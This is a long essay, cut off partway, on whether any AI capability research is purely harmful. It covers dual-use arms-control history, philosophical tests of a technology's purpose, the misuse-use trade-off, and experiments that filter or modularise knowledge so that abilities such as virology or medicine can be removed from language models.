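# Is any AI capability research single-purpose?

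## What "single-purpose" could mean

AI capability research is work that gives AI systems new abilities or improves the ones they have. Most of it can serve good or bad ends, so a government that restricts it to prevent harm also gives up some of the benefit. Some proposals are meant to avoid that loss by restricting only research that can do nothing but harm. They can work only if such research exists and a regulator could recognise it.

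Regulators faced the same sorting problem long before AI. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited German manufacture of arms, munitions and other war material, and the Allies sent inspectors to enforce the limits. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes what followed, drawing on the historian Richard Shuster. The inspectors had orders to separate "machinery for general use" from machinery "especially intended for the manufacture of war material", such as the lathes that shape artillery pieces, but many machines served both purposes. Germany had about 7,000 factories, many of them able to make both military and commercial goods, and the Germans argued that they needed the factories to earn money for reparations. One firm, Rhein-Metall, made artillery under the guise of railway development. The Allies eventually stopped relying on a classification of machines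 and monitored their use instead. They left much of the machine-tool base in place and sent inspectors back, repeatedly and without warning, to check whether anyone had secretly converted a factory to military work.

"Dual use" has two meanings that are often confused. In export law, a dual-use item has both civilian and military uses. In most writing on AI, the phrase means having both beneficial and harmful uses; *ConceptGuard* (2026), a study of how to remove knowledge from language models, applies it to capabilities and ideas that are not harmful in themselves but can become so in context. Military uses can be beneficial and civilian uses harmful: a missile battery can protect the people of a city, and civilian software can be used to defraud pensioners. The bioethicist Williams-Jones, in *When Intent Isn’t Enough*, finds both distinctions too simple, because research moves between sectors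 and people repurpose it in ways that are hard to predict.

Single-purpose research has no substantial use other than a harmful one. Without the word "substantial", the category would be empty, because an ingenious person could think of some innocent use for almost anything. Since whether a use is substantial is a matter of degree, single-purpose research sits at one end of a scale of use-specificity, the degree to which the realistic uses of a capability fall on one side, harmful or beneficial. A landmine detector is highly use-specific on the beneficial side, while a text editor is hardly use-specific at all. Vaynman and Volpe grade 24 weapons technologies on two related scales, distinguishability (how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use) and integration (how widely both sectors use the technology).

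### Five levels

Whether something in AI is single-purpose depends a good deal on what kind of thing it is. A rule could apply to a general method, a trained capability, a specialised model or dataset, a finished system, or an act. Object detection, in which software finds and names the things in a picture, can illustrate all five, and most of its uses are ordinary.

A general method is a recipe for building models. YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", is one of the best-known families of recipes for object detection. *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) describes a version that lays a grid over the image and proposes three boxes at each cell. For every box, the network produces four numbers for position and size, one score for whether the box contains an object, and one score for each category. With 80 categories, that makes 3 × (4 + 1 + 80) = 255 numbers per cell. To train the network,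 developers give it images on which people have already drawn the right boxes, and a program adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, step by step to reduce its errors.

Researchers then compare detectors on a benchmark, a standard test. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) defines a benchmark as consisting of datasets, performance metrics, an operational context and the hardware that runs the system. Redmon and Farhadi used COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs. Their detector took 51 milliseconds per image and scored 57.9 out of 100 under the more lenient of two scoring rules, which accepts a box that overlaps the true one by at least half.

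In the sum above, only the 80 relates to subject matter. The same arithmetic can detect other things with a different category list and different training images. *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (2025) describes a YOLO detector that finds people in drone images during wilderness searches, and *Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion* (2025) describes one that finds landmines. In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) applied the method to military scenes, with both defensive and offensive operations in mind.

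The inventors of such methods know this. Redmon and Farhadi hoped that people would use their detectors to count zebras in national parks, but worried about the harvesting of personal data and about military killing. A footnote lists Google and the US Office of Naval Research as funders. *Gold-YOLO* (2023), a later refinement, lists earlier disease diagnosis and safer roads among the benefits, and target recognition by drones among the risks. The paper promises every effort to prevent military use of the model, but it is hard to see how anyone could keep that promise once a method is published.

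A trained capability is what a model can do after training, regardless of how people use it. MegaDetector, a widely used wildlife model, marks animals, people and vehicles in pictures from motion-triggered cameras called camera traps. *GreenCrossingAI* (2025) quotes its creator, Dan Morris, as saying that people mainly use it to discard blank images from large surveys. But a model that finds people and vehicles in remote places would also interest a border patrol. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents, divides a use into five components: domain, purpose, capability, user and subject. Knowing what MegaDetector can do identifies only the capability. Inferring use from capability is even harder with large language models, because their general capability, a broad skill in reasoning, coding and language, applies to so many tasks.

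Specialised models usually come from fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, narrower set of examples. This can take little computing time once somebody else has released a good starting model. In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, the computer scientist Fergus (2026) adapted a classifier of European wildlife to 28 classes of British animals. He left MegaDetector, which finds the animals, unchanged and replaced the classifier's final layer, which assigns the names, with a blank one. He trained that layer alone, then allowed small adjustments to the last four of the network's 24 blocks. The training took 48 minutes on one graphics processor. On British test photographs, the new model gave the exact species, or correctly reported an empty frame, 88.8% of the time, against 56.5% and 59.0% for two models with wider coverage. Much of that gap reflects finer labels.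 When Fergus accepted "squirrel" for either British species, one of the wider models did slightly better than his. Training on a tenth of the data, about 150 examples per class, gave similar accuracy in roughly 22 minutes.

Even a model this narrow can serve more than one purpose. British conservationists protect the native red squirrel and try to reduce the invasive grey, so someone could use a model that tells the two apart to keep reds out of a feeder, deliver contraceptive bait to greys, or set a trap.

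Datasets can be narrower still. In *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) describe a public collection of 608 labelled images of American and allied warships, but they could not establish who had made it or why. The evidence fitted a university researcher testing ship detection, a navy scientist or a student hoping to impress defence employers. Ship detection also helps to track illicit fishing. Gupta and Reddie, who both worked on that paper, later wrote without the earlier caution that the dataset was created to train a model to identify and target destroyers. They may well be right, but they are inferring the dataset's purpose from what its images show, and the earlier paper explains why that inference is unreliable.

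A finished system combines a model with inputs, settings and recipients. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) describes Trap Tracker RT, which runs a detector on pictures from camera traps and emails an alert when it detects something on a watch-list. Each organisation chooses the species, the confidence that triggers an alert and the people who receive it. An outsider could learn far more about the system's purpose from those settings than from the detector's weights. A watch-list that includes "person" would still leave some doubt, because the same alert may lead rangers to a poacher or to a resident collecting firewood.

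Looking at a specific act resolves most of the remaining ambiguity about purpose. At one Kenyan site, a project to reduce conflict between people and elephants has connected Trap Tracker RT to a water supply. When a camera detects an elephant, the alert opens a valve that feeds a well the local community shares. The purpose is clear without studying the model. Rangers who arrest a poacher are doing something different, and so is a poacher who gets hold of the image stream, which Fergus compares to a live map of where rare animals are. The detector could be identical in all these cases. People can still lie about what they are doing, as Rhein-Metall did, but an inspector can at least observe their conduct.

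### One function and only wrongful use

Calling research single-purpose means judging that every realistic use of it would be wrong. A tool can have only one function without meeting that standard, though narrow tools are easily mistaken for bad ones. Some predator traps in New Zealand, for example, carry a camera and arm themselves only when a model recognises the target species, and conservationists regard that one function as a good one.

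The difference between having one function and having only harmful uses is clearest in weapons. An interceptor missile exists to destroy aircraft and other missiles. Vaynman and Volpe rate air defence as easy to tell apart from civilian radar and rockets, and they say its main goal is to protect other forces and civilian assets. (Its parts are less specialised. When the US military retired its Nike Ajax missiles in the 1960s, NASA used the leftover booster motors in research rockets.) A system that selects targets for such a missile may have a single function and still serve a lawful defence.

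The law of armed conflict also takes use into account. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to assess whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon. Gupta and Reddie stress that this review covers effects, foreseeable use and operational context as well as physical make-up. A targeting system that soldiers can direct at military objectives while sparing civilians could pass, even though targeting is all it does. Gupta and Reddie's definition of AI weaponisation has a different purpose and covers any AI system with the immediate capability to cause harm or to create an asymmetric advantage in conflict. A lawful air-defence model could fall under that definition, so a list based on it would be a list of weapons, some of which have legitimate uses.

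If every use of a weapon is wrong, as a pacifist believes, then much targeting research is single-purpose. Technical evidence will not settle whether the pacifist is right, because that is a question about the ethics of war. Anyone who accepts that some armed defence is legitimate needs a narrower category than "military" to define single-purpose research.

### Two questions and four cases

Whether any AI research has only harmful uses is a separate question from whether a rule against such research can avoid also restricting general capability research. A harmful-only project might exist but differ so little from ordinary work that no workable rule could single it out. Or there might be no strictly harmful-only research, but a rule against highly use-specific work might still prevent more harm than it caused.

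The question about rules is hard partly because a model's purpose is clearest when someone uses it, and by then its developer may have lost control of it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines open-weight models as those whose parameters anyone can download, modify and fine-tune. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch what customers ask of it and refuse some requests. A developer who publishes the weights cannot do this once others run the model themselves. Fergus cannot say how many images people have processed with his Trap Tracker software, because it runs on their own computers. A regulator who waits to see how a model is used may find that it has been public for years.

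That is an argument for acting earlier, on the capability itself, but doing so also prevents some beneficial uses. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) uses the term "misuse-use trade-off" for the amount of beneficial use lost for each harmful use that a restriction prevents. The paper predicts that restrictions on capabilities will become more justified as the possible harm grows, as other defences weaken and as more precise techniques appear. Precision is still limited. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), machine unlearning, which suppresses chosen abilities in a model after training, can make models safer while sacrificing some positive uses.

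Gupta and Reddie would draw the line by how much effort it takes to convert a model to another use. A crop-monitoring model that needs substantial retraining before it can identify military targets falls outside their definition, whatever its potential. This leaves room for ordinary research, but the line moves as retraining gets easier. The British wildlife model took less than an hour to retrain, though only from one set of animals to another. Retraining from crops to military targets would presumably take longer, and how much longer depends on the data and starting models that other people have released. A rule can also be based on purpose instead of on the thing itself, as in the chemical and biological weapons treaties, but outsiders may be unable to establish a purpose, as the warship dataset illustrates.

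Four areas of research are useful for testing both questions. Persuasion research studies how well AI systems change people's minds, a skill as useful to fraudsters as to public-health campaigns. Biological design tools learn from biological data to predict or design molecules, proteins or genomes. The worry is that a tool for finding medicines could also help someone find a poison or a pathogen. Targeting research develops systems that pick out things to attack, and it looks the most single-purpose of the four. Cyber-offence research builds systems that find and exploit software flaws, but people who repair software also need to find those flaws.

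## Tests for deciding what a technology is for

A regulator could decide what a technology is for by looking at the designer's intention, the features of the design, or how people actually use it. A fourth test is whether anyone would still want the technology if its harmful use were impossible. Laws that ban tools "primarily designed" for a forbidden purpose rely on versions of these tests. Each test works on easy cases but gives the wrong answer for some familiar technology.

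### Intention and features

The designer's intention doesn't settle what a technology is for, because people often use things in ways their makers did not intend. Germany built the V-2 rocket to bombard cities, but early research rockets, as Vaynman and Volpe recount, used V-2 boosters to carry scientific instruments, much as NASA later used its surplus Nike motors. Tools built for good purposes can also be used for harm. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, by the policy researchers Anderljung and Hazell, describes how two scientists in 2021 got a drug-discovery program to produce a list of more than 40,000 predicted toxins.

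Intentions are also hard to establish. In 1980 the political theorist Langdon Winner claimed that the planner Robert Moses had built low bridges over the Long Island parkways to keep buses, and the black passengers who relied on them, away from the beaches. Later scholars disputed the story, and the philosopher Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, accepts it only for the sake of argument. A company accused of building a harmful AI tool would similarly dispute what it had intended, and would have more reason to mislead. Gupta and Reddie concede that intent is hard to prove and is not enough to prevent harm.

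The features of a design can at least be inspected, and Miller offers a principle for inferring a purpose from them. If a thing needs certain physical features to perform a morally loaded function well, and those features have no other reasonable justification, then the thing embodies the value associated with that function. Miller mentions city benches with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from lying down. The principle comes close to a definition of "single-purpose", because it applies only when there is no other good reason for the feature. But other reasons are easy to find. For example, a bar between two seats also helps a person with bad knees to stand up.

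The philosopher Joseph Pitt holds that technology is value-neutral. He denies that things can contain values and thinks only what people do with them is good or bad. Many people outside philosophy assume something similar, but Heyndels, reviewing the debate, finds that philosophers rarely defend the thesis explicitly and names Pitt as the clear exception. Miller reconstructs Pitt's argument as follows. If things contained values in any interesting sense, we could find those values by examining the things. We can't, so either the values are not there or the claim that they are is trivial. Pitt imagines a reader with the blueprint of one of Moses's bridges and tells him, "Please point to the place where we see the value." The drawing shows the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, but nothing marks one number as racist and the other as ordinary engineering. Pitt also asks whose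 values a thing would contain. A university's football stadium may mean prestige to the president and a step towards a professional career to the players.

Miller rejects both steps. A value can be present without anyone noticing it, and Moses's bridges, if Winner was right, worked well because drivers took them for ordinary bridges. In other cases people can easily identify the value, as when the design documents of a computer game for teaching girls to program named gender equity as a guiding value. As for the stadium, Miller compares values to money. A five-dollar bill is still a five-dollar bill even if some people do not believe it is.

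A regulator doesn't need to settle much of this dispute. Pitt and Miller could agree that a tall bus will not fit under a low bridge, and a rule about bridges could be based on that fact. Pitt's challenge is harder to meet for AI, because a trained model is a very long list of numbers, and reading a purpose from them is much harder than reading one from a blueprint. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) take a view close to Pitt's: a tendency towards attack or defence is not intrinsic to AI but depends on how people develop, deploy and control it, with "some notable exceptions". If single-purpose AI research exists, it belongs among those exceptions.

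### Use and demand

Counting how people use a technology lets a regulator avoid examining its design or guessing at motives, but frequency is a poor guide to purpose. Armed forces have used nuclear weapons in war twice, and nearly every warhead built since has stayed in storage or on standby. Miller carried an M-16 rifle for about three years of military service in a non-combat role, and says it felt like a heavy broomstick. Counting can also make a harmful use look like the purpose. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in stopping it. A count of messages might then suggest that email was a tool for spammers, but nobody would ban email on that ground. If a model's weights are already public, the count also comes too late for a regulator to restrict access to it.

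The fourth test is to ask who would still want a technology if its harmful use were impossible. Anderljung and Hazell argue that we should prefer some capabilities not to exist, and give the example of DeepNude, an application that removed the clothing from pictures of people. DeepNude would lose most of its appeal if it couldn't make such images of people without their consent. Their other example is a model that removes the watermarks identifying AI-generated images. They claim only that such models probably do more harm than good, and they are right to be careful, because engineers who design watermarks need something to test them against.

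Taken literally, the demand test would fail much defensive work. Researchers looking for antidotes want to know about new toxins, and Anderljung and Hazell suggest an approval process that would give them access to model predictions withheld from everyone else. If poisoning were impossible, nobody would need antidotes or the predictions used to develop them. Locks would fail the test too, since people buy them only because burglars exist. The test works better if we imagine away only the harm that the tool itself can do and leave other dangers in place. Antidote researchers would then still want the predictions, while most of DeepNude's users would still lose interest.

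This version comes closest to the definition of single-purpose research, as long as "harmful" means wrongful. An army has no use for a rifle that cannot hurt anyone, but it would still want one that could hurt only unlawful attackers.

### Forge's case against weapons research

The philosopher John Forge argues in two books that it is wrong to take part in weapons research. He says its primary purpose is to produce the means to harm others, and that no justification for taking part survives scrutiny. In an earlier article, *The Morality of weapons research*, he also holds that no weapon is inherently defensive, so no weapons research is either. An air-defence battery, for example, can protect a city from bombers, but it can also protect an invading army.

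The usual justification for weapons research is that states need weapons to defend themselves and deter attack. *The Case Against Weapons Research* (Forge, 2014) argues that this justification fails because research produces designs, and designers cannot know who will use their designs in the future or for what. An engineer who works for a government with a just cause today may be arming a much worse one later. This is a serious argument, and it applies especially to AI because a published model can spread around the world in a day.

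It does not, however, show that weapons research is single-purpose. Forge bases the case on the principle that harming without justification is always wrong, which allows that some harm may be justified. Research that would help a country repel an invasion has a good use, even if the engineer cannot rule out bad ones. Forge also does not think engineers have an absolute duty to avoid providing the means to harm. And if nobody can foresee how people will use a design, nobody can be sure that all its uses will be bad. NASA's scientists, for example, were among the unforeseen users of the Nike missile.

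Forge and Pitt also disagree less than they appear to. Pitt accepts that people build things for particular purposes, and denies only that the things themselves contain those purposes. Forge blames researchers for the research they do. Someone could consistently hold that a rifle has no values and that designing it was wrong. Their disagreement about purpose is mostly about how to judge conduct, so a regulator cannot resolve it by examining an AI model more closely.

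### Telling military from civilian use

Vaynman and Volpe ask whether a state's activity is military or civilian, a narrower question that outsiders have a better chance of answering. They grade a technology's distinguishability by four attributes. The first is its physical properties, such as the large guns and heavy armour that a warship has and a cargo ship lacks. The second is its development process, since some weapons need their own equipment and production methods while others are made on the same production lines as civilian goods. The third is doctrine and deployment, which covers where and how armed forces station the technology. The fourth is conversion speed, the time it takes to turn the civilian version into a military one.

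They grade integration by two attributes. Pervasiveness is the range of tasks for which soldiers and civilians use the technology. Marginal cost is the cost of developing and deploying each additional unit, and cheap technologies tend to spread. Integration matters because arms control depends on inspection. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but if a technology is widely used, an inspector checking one weapon may also learn about many other weapons and about trade secrets. A state may then refuse the inspection even if it has nothing to hide about that weapon.

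Vaynman and Volpe applied this scheme to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the Industrial Revolution, from airships, torpedoes and armoured railcars to drones and cyber weapons. They weighed each technology's attributes against each other, then gave it an overall grade of high or low on each scale. Some grades changed over time, so there are 29 cases, which fall into four groups.

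| Military and civilian uses | Spread | Cases | Examples | Arms control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970, early satellites | Agreements, with few obstacles from the technology |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | 6 | Nuclear technology, hypersonic vehicles | Some agreements, with close inspection or narrow bans |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Many agreements, with limited inspection or none |
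| Hard to tell apart | Wide | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, satellites since 1970 | Almost none |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last group the "dead zone". States needed intrusive inspections to detect cheating there, but those inspections risked exposing too much. The only agreement to emerge was the Biological Weapons Convention, which had serious verification problems.

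Rockets became easier to classify as military or civilian over the same period that satellites became harder to classify. When the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles in 1964, it asked for extensive inspections because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the Soviets were putting missiles in hardened silos, while their space rockets had grown larger and still lifted off from well-known open sites. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed to limit long-range missiles. With satellites, a spacecraft that can dock with one to repair it can also dock to sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989, and the Soviets repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons.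 Evidently, engineers and governments can change how easy it is to tell a technology's uses apart after it is invented, sometimes without meaning to.

For AI, Vaynman and Volpe forecast "insurmountable challenges". They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones from the outside, so an inspector would have to examine the code to find a system's purpose. They also expect states to refuse that access, because AI will become part of many other military and commercial products. They advise governments to regulate what states do and watch for the effects, instead of trying to control what states develop or own. They admit that this approach lets governments respond only after the damage is done.

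The forecast is less certain than the history behind it. Vaynman and Volpe left components, enabling technologies and means of production out of their 24 technologies, and AI, which they call an enabling technology, resembles those more than it resembles a torpedo. They quickly graded some of the excluded technologies, and rated both semiconductors and high-performance computers as widespread and hard to classify. No treaty limits either one, but they point out that states never had much reason to want such a treaty. We can therefore infer little from its absence about what states would do if they were frightened of AI.

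An inspector could also see more than the forecast suggests. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain amount of computation. A large training cluster is hard to hide because it contains thousands of advanced chips and needs a great deal of power and cooling. Daley is only cautiously hopeful, because one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence work and the military, and the records that prove compliance may also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power. Better analysis of these records makes cheating easier to catch, but it also helps spies learn more from them. Under such an agreement, an inspector would learn how much computation went into a model but not what the model was for.

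### Two ways to draw the line for AI

Distinguishability can change, so perhaps governments could increase it. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, written while he worked at OpenAI, takes up this idea for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks. He rates distinguishability at each stage of development as very low for algorithms, low for training data, low to medium for computing power, medium for software and high for military hardware. He gives the model itself no fixed rating because its military and civilian uses become harder to separate as it becomes more general. Fine-tuning data reveals more about a model's intended use than the much larger dataset used in initial training, because a developer chooses it for a particular task.

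A technology with a narrow use can reassure a rival. Hickey's example is Aegis, an American missile-defence system that can stop short- and medium-range missiles but does poorly against longer-range ones. The United States could deploy it to signal concern about Iran without threatening Russia's long-range missiles. A more general system, able to predict the path of many kinds of missile, would be less reassuring.

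Hickey proposes four ways to keep uses apart:

- agree on red lines, such as a ban on models that can copy themselves;
- share information, including the results of tests in which states examine each other's models;
- use satellites, sensors and AI analysis to check compliance from a distance;
- limit the weapons that militaries combine with AI, instead of the models.

Hickey considers limits on weapons more workable than limits on models because, as the grades show, a missile launcher is easier to recognise than an algorithm. But an inspector standing beside the launcher would still struggle to confirm which model it was running, because the owner can easily change the software. Limits on launchers might make war less likely, but they would not restrict AI research or help anyone decide which research is single-purpose.

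Gupta and Reddie want to classify AI systems, but they dislike the current practice of using computing power as a proxy for danger. Under their definition, either deliberate use to cause harm or the immediate capability to cause it counts as weaponisation. The harm can be physical, digital or psychological. Giving an attacker substantial help also counts, for example by reducing the skill or time an attack requires. Regulators can use intention to distinguish a terrorist group from a toxicologist who asks similar questions, but they do not have to prove it when a system meets the capability test.

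Ease of conversion limits the category. A system falls inside it only if small, cheap changes would make it dangerous, which excludes the crop-monitoring model. To decide whether a system falls inside, Gupta and Reddie would test what it can do, such as how well it recognises targets when its sensors are degraded. They acknowledge that developers may tune their systems to such tests, and that the choice of what to measure is open to dispute.

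This definition is a better guide to danger than computing power, since a small specialised model can do more damage than a large general one. But it does not identify single-purpose systems, and Gupta and Reddie do not say that it does. A program that finds unknown software flaws and shows how to exploit them would count as a weaponised capability even if its only owner were a hospital checking its own network. A regulator using the definition would know the program was dangerous but would still have to find out how much good it did.

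### Restricting a capability that has good uses

Anderljung and Hazell address that last problem by assessing the misuse-use trade-off as the product of two ratios. The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from use. The targetedness ratio is the share of the harm that a restriction prevents divided by the share of the benefit that it destroys. (One sentence in their paper inverts this ratio, but their formula has it this way round.) If the product is greater than 1, the harm that the restriction prevents is greater than the benefit it destroys.

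Suppose that people use a model 10,000 times. 9,900 of the uses are good and produce 1 unit of benefit each, and 100 are bad and do 50 units of harm each. A restriction that blocks 90% of the bad uses and 10% of the good ones prevents 90 × 50 = 4,500 units of harm and loses 990 × 1 = 990 units of benefit. The value ratio is 5,000 ÷ 9,900, or about 0.51, and the targetedness ratio is 90 ÷ 10 = 9, so their product is about 4.5. The restriction is well worth having, even though 99% of all uses are good and 990 of the 1,080 uses it blocks are good.

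Now suppose that each bad use does only 5 units of harm. The same restriction prevents 450 units of harm but still causes 990, so it does more harm than it prevents. It breaks even when each bad use does 11 units of harm.

Precision matters as much as severity, and the assumed rates of 90% and 10% are generous. Anderljung and Hazell mention an OpenAI classifier meant to recognise AI-written text, which caught 26% of such text and wrongly flagged 9% of the rest. In the first invented case, a restriction with those rates would prevent 1,300 of harm and lose 891 of benefit. Modest enforcement costs could wipe out that small gain. In the second case, the restriction would prevent only 130 of harm and lose the same 891 of benefit.

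A restriction can therefore be justified even if the capability is far from single-purpose. Single-purpose research is the extreme case, in which there is so little benefit to lose that almost any effective restriction is justified. In other cases, a regulator has to weigh the harm prevented against the benefits lost. That calculation omits the privacy users lose when a company checks them, the possibility that a determined criminal will train his own model, and the alternatives to a restriction. Anderljung and Hazell point out that societies mostly deal with deliberate harm by catching and punishing the people who cause it, which tends to be more precise because investigators by then know what the person did. They think it is better to restrict the capability when punishment would come too late, as with a chemical attack.

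Only evidence about a particular capability can show how many people use it well, how much damage the other users do, and whether defenders need the same tool as attackers. Ethics can help us decide which harms are wrongful, but people who agree on the ethics may still disagree about all of these facts. The targetedness ratio also depends on whether engineers can remove one ability from a model without damaging related ones. If finding a flaw takes mostly the same knowledge as repairing it, a restriction that blocks 90% of the attacks may block well over 10% of the repairs.

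## Experiments that remove one ability from a model

Engineers can keep much of a subject out of an AI model while leaving the model's other abilities almost intact. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 did this with medicine, virology and related subjects, in models far smaller than those the leading companies sell. None of them removed only the harmful uses of a subject, which is what a regulator worried about lost benefits would most want.

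A language model's training starts with pretraining, the longest stage, in which the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Training lowers the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts. Machine unlearning is an attempt to remove an ability after pretraining by suppressing what the model has learned. Data filtering leaves chosen material out of the pretraining text, so the model never learns it. Modular training keeps the material but directs what the model learns from it into a separate part that the developer can switch off.

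### Filtering documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning information that might help someone make a biological weapon. As a fairly harmless stand-in, they used published biology that specialists regard as close to the dangerous material.

Their filter had two steps. First, a program searched every document for a list of terms that a language model had drawn from papers selected by experts. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training text. Second, a small classifier estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain the unwanted knowledge, and the filter dropped those above a threshold. Together, the two steps added less than 1% to the training computation. A stricter version skipped the classifier and dropped every document that contained two or more of the terms.

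The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in how that text was filtered. To measure hazardous knowledge, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public test with four possible answers to each question, so guessing scores about 25%. In one format, the model saw all four answers together. In the other, the researchers calculated the probability it gave each answer without showing it the other options. They also used MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, to measure how much the filter had damaged the models' other knowledge.

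| Training text | Hazard test, options together | Hazard test, options apart | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Word list, plus classifier in the last stage of training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |

General knowledge hardly changed. The size of the fall in hazardous knowledge depends on the question format. When the options were presented together, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance and the model in the second row scored 9, so half of the advantage over guessing remained. When the options were presented separately, the advantage fell from 11 points to less than 2. Skill at choosing between visible options, which a model can learn from any exam, may explain much of the difference between the formats.

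The filter also removed a good deal of harmless text. The team published random samples of what it removed even with the classifier in place, including a news report on oil prices that mentioned COVID-19, an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. Other removed text would matter more to a doctor, such as a review of possible infectious causes of Crohn's disease, an article on why patients reject transplanted lungs, and advice on making the antibiotic amoxicillin work against resistant bacteria. O'Brien and colleagues say they preferred to remove too much, and they did not measure how often the filter was wrong on the real training text. They expect better classifiers to make fewer mistakes.

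Filtering may suit some kinds of ability much better than others. Two other teams had filtered toxic and other harmful writing out of training text, and their models sometimes resisted hostile prompts less well than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest an explanation, which they acknowledge is speculative. A filter can find scientific facts because they are precise and come from a small share of documents. A tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge, and a model can pick it up from almost any text. If they are right, persuasion is a poor candidate for filtering, because people try to change each other's minds in nearly every kind of writing.

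### Filtering single words

Filtering data by whole documents is imprecise. If an article about growing vegetables in water contains one clause about food poisoning, the filter must either keep the clause or discard the article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they tried to remove medical ability while keeping ability in biology, a closely related subject.

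Rathi and Radford first needed to identify the medical tokens. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the internal activity of an existing language model into patterns that people can often interpret. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated several medical patterns, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated such patterns more weakly. That way, all of a phrase like "insert the catheter" could count as medical, not only its last word. Running the autoencoder on all the training text would have taken too much computation, so they used its labels to train a small classifier. The classifier reads the text in both directions, because "virus" may refer to an illness or a computer program, and the words that show which is meant may come later.

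The classifier then marked the medical tokens throughout the training text. Neither version of the method trained the new model to predict the marked tokens. One version left them in the text for the model to read, and the other replaced them with a blank placeholder.

Rathi and Radford trained models of 521 million parameters with filters that removed between 3% and 50% of the text. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens consistently caused less unintended loss of ability in biology than filtering documents did. They also trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that both kinds of filter had more effect on larger models. At the largest size, the model trained with placeholders in place of filtered tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was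 about 1/30.

The largest token-filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than the unfiltered model in biology and about equally well in other subjects. Their free-form answers to patients' questions used medical vocabulary, but rarely correctly, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

The removal was clean, but medicine and biology have their own large vocabularies. The trend with size also may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses, and 1.8 billion parameters is small by current standards.

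### Modules that a developer can switch off

A company may want to offer a model's virology knowledge to a hospital but withhold it from the public. With filtering, it would have to train a separate model for every combination of subjects. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get all the combinations from one training run. Each layer of the model has a large shared part and several small modules, one for each subject the developer may later want to remove. The main experiment used an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that is rare in public code.

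Training goes as follows:

1. The developer labels each batch of text as general or as belonging to one of the four subjects.
2. When a virology batch comes up, the shared part and the virology module process it together. The program always adjusts the module, but adjusts the shared part only half the time.
3. When a general batch comes up, the program adjusts the shared part. One time in five, it also switches on a module at random and adjusts that too, so that the shared part learns to work whether or not a module is running.
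4. After training, the developer switches each module on or off. Four modules give 16 combinations.

To judge the result, Roland and colleagues needed a measure that would mean the same thing for virology as for Lisp. Differences in loss do not, because some subjects are harder to predict than others and because loss falls more and more slowly as training goes on. They therefore converted loss into training time. They trained an ordinary model on all the text and recorded its loss on each subject about 100 times along the way. Then they fitted a curve of the form L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α), where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are constants for that subject. Reading the curve backwards gives the step at which the ordinary model reached any given loss. The compute ratio is

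compute ratio = (step at which the ordinary model reached the tested model's loss) ÷ (step at which it reached its own final loss).

The ratio is 1 if the tested model performs as well on the subject as the ordinary one, and near 0 if it has barely begun to learn the subject.

Suppose an ordinary model's loss on a subject after s training steps follows the invented curve L(s) = 10 × s^(−0.2). After 10,000 steps, its loss is about 1.58. If a filtered model finishes with a loss of 1.73 on the same subject, it matches the ordinary model at about step 6,500, so the compute ratio is 6,500 ÷ 10,000, or 0.65. The filtered model's loss is only 9% higher, but the difference is equivalent to 35% less training.

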